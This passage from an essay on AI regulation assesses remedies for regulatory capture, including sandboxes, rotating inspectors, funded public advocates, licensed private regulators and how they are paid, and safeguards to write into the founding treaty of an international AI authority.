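He is similarly cautious about sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, pioneered them in 2016, and they give officials hands-on experience. But running one can cost six figures, the chosen companies may get preferential treatment, and a regulator that uses sandboxes instead of building its own expertise may become more dependent on industry. Sandboxes also suit a new payment app better than a frontier model, because they limit harm by limiting the number of customers, and a model may be dangerous before it has any customers.

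The brief is more useful as a list of risks than as evidence about what works, because it doesn't measure how much any of these methods taught officials or shifted decisions. Some of its examples of capture would fail Carpenter and Moss's standard. For instance, it cites the repeal of American net neutrality rules under a former Verizon lawyer, which shows only a possible motive and an unpopular result. Its advice to combine several methods is sensible only if they draw on different people. If the same six companies supply the secondees, the sandbox projects and half the advisory panel, officials will hear the same views in all three settings.

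The case for rotating staff follows more directly from Kwak's account of relationships. An authority could move its inspectors from one AI company to another every two or three years, before friendships had much time to form. They would lose some detailed knowledge but gain a basis for comparison, which the FSA's RBS team lacked. There is little evidence for rotation. The survey of Dutch supervisors suggests that a strong professional identity offsets sympathy for the industry, so building that identity may matter more than where the regulator recruits.

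### Critics inside and advocates outside

A regulator can also make sure that somebody challenges its views. Before the financial crisis, the IMF had a good internal critic in Raghuram Rajan, but other staff thought strong dissent could end a career. Barr is better protected, since Fed governors serve long fixed terms and publish their dissents. His dissent did not stop the stress-test changes, but outsiders can now check his predictions against what happens. Carmen Segarra, an examiner who could take her complaint only to her superiors, had to make secret recordings to get a similar hearing.

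Critics outside the regulator need money more than protection. According to Wagner, groups that represent the public drop out of long technical disputes because they can't afford to keep reading the documents. The Canada Energy Regulator pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings. Peru's telecoms and energy regulators publish tables explaining why they accepted or rejected each comment. Von Knebel recommends both practices. Paying advocates helps under both diagnoses, because they bring evidence the companies didn't select and they keep showing up, and Kwak thinks regular presence is a large part of the industry's advantage.

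But he doesn't report whether the payments changed any decisions, and whoever hands out the money could favour groups that cause little trouble. Members from outside industry can also have very little influence. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

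### Paying private regulators

Some people think governments will never match companies' expertise and should license others to regulate. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, such as high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make a biological weapon, and license several private regulators able to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would audit their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to hire a regulator under the proposal.

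Proponents of private regulators argue that these bodies could attract investors and engineers whom a government can't, and that officials would find it easier to oversee five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. Each country could also license only the regulators it trusted, so America and China would not have to agree on technical rules.

The companies that pay the private regulators are the most likely to capture them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite the agencies that rated securities before the financial crisis with no formal government oversight. They also accept that the market may fail where only two or three companies develop a kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that. If six companies were split equally among three private regulators, losing one client would halve a regulator's income. With 1,000 companies and ten regulators, the regulator would lose about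 1%.

How the government pays the private regulators matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model companies that can see how hard a regulator works before deciding whether to be careful. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 unit per company, and the government pays it 2 units for each unsafe company it catches. If the regulator invests in good testing, companies behave, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit, which is worse than doing nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something.

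A diligent private regulator then gets 2 units and keeps 1 after costs. A lazy one spends nothing and keeps both units unless the government catches it, so diligence is more profitable only if the government catches more than half of the lazy ones. If the government paid 4 units, it would need to catch only a quarter, but the scheme would cost twice as much. Either way, the government needs testers good enough to find what the private regulators missed, and Hadfield and Clark agree that it would still need its own experts.

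*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies certify AI companies. A certified company could not be sued for harm its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball is wary of a single public regulator partly because AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and others, who could lobby the regulator to hold the technology back. He suggests limiting the share of a private body's staff who come from the industry, requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and keeping people who recently left the industry off its board.

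His main defence against lax oversight is that if the government withdraws a private body's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, so a careful company would have reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But suppose the protection is worth $100 million a year to the company and a lenient body saves it $10 million a year. The company should leave only if it thinks the chance of losing the protection is above 10% a year. Many companies would probably stay, because serious failures are rare and a government might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's mistake.

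Private regulators would also become an industry with interests of their own, and Stigler would expect them to seek rules that keep out newcomers. According to von Knebel, credit rating agencies did this by lobbying the SEC for a designation that was hard for competitors to get. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) instead proposes a flexible public regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain. Such a body could also be captured, but it would not depend on the companies for business.

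### What an international authority could adopt at its founding

If Lall is right that early decisions become difficult to change because everyone builds on them, the authority's founding treaty is the best place for these protections. It should give the authority its own testers and require companies to register their tests. It should also specify which parts of the authority's methods are open to comment, since leaving this unclear led to a lawsuit against the Fed. One reasonable rule would be to publish the methods and results every year but keep the exact test cases secret until the authority has replaced them. A simple cap on computing could limit what a company gains by fooling the tests, much as the output floor does for banks.

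The treaty could stop companies from voting on final decisions, as the EU did for some telecoms standards in 2022. It could also give senior officials fixed terms, let them publish dissents, and reserve a fixed share of the budget for public advocates, so that officials could not cut their funding after a hostile hearing. Capping the number of staff from any one company would be better than capping the number from the whole industry, because former employees of rivals can check each other. The authority should also record who made each decision and where they used to work, so that researchers can make the comparison that confidential files have prevented in banking.

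Nobody has shown that any of these remedies corrects a mistake shared by nearly all the experts, inside and outside the industry. The Fed's models would have been little help in 2006 if the economists building them had believed, as most did, that house prices would not fall nationwide. Rival sources and public advocates help only if one of them knows better, and perhaps nobody does when an AI model's abilities surprise its own developers. The remedies also cannot make a government listen. American officials took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without paying much attention to their own testing centre, and they could have paid as little attention to a better-staffed or more independent one.
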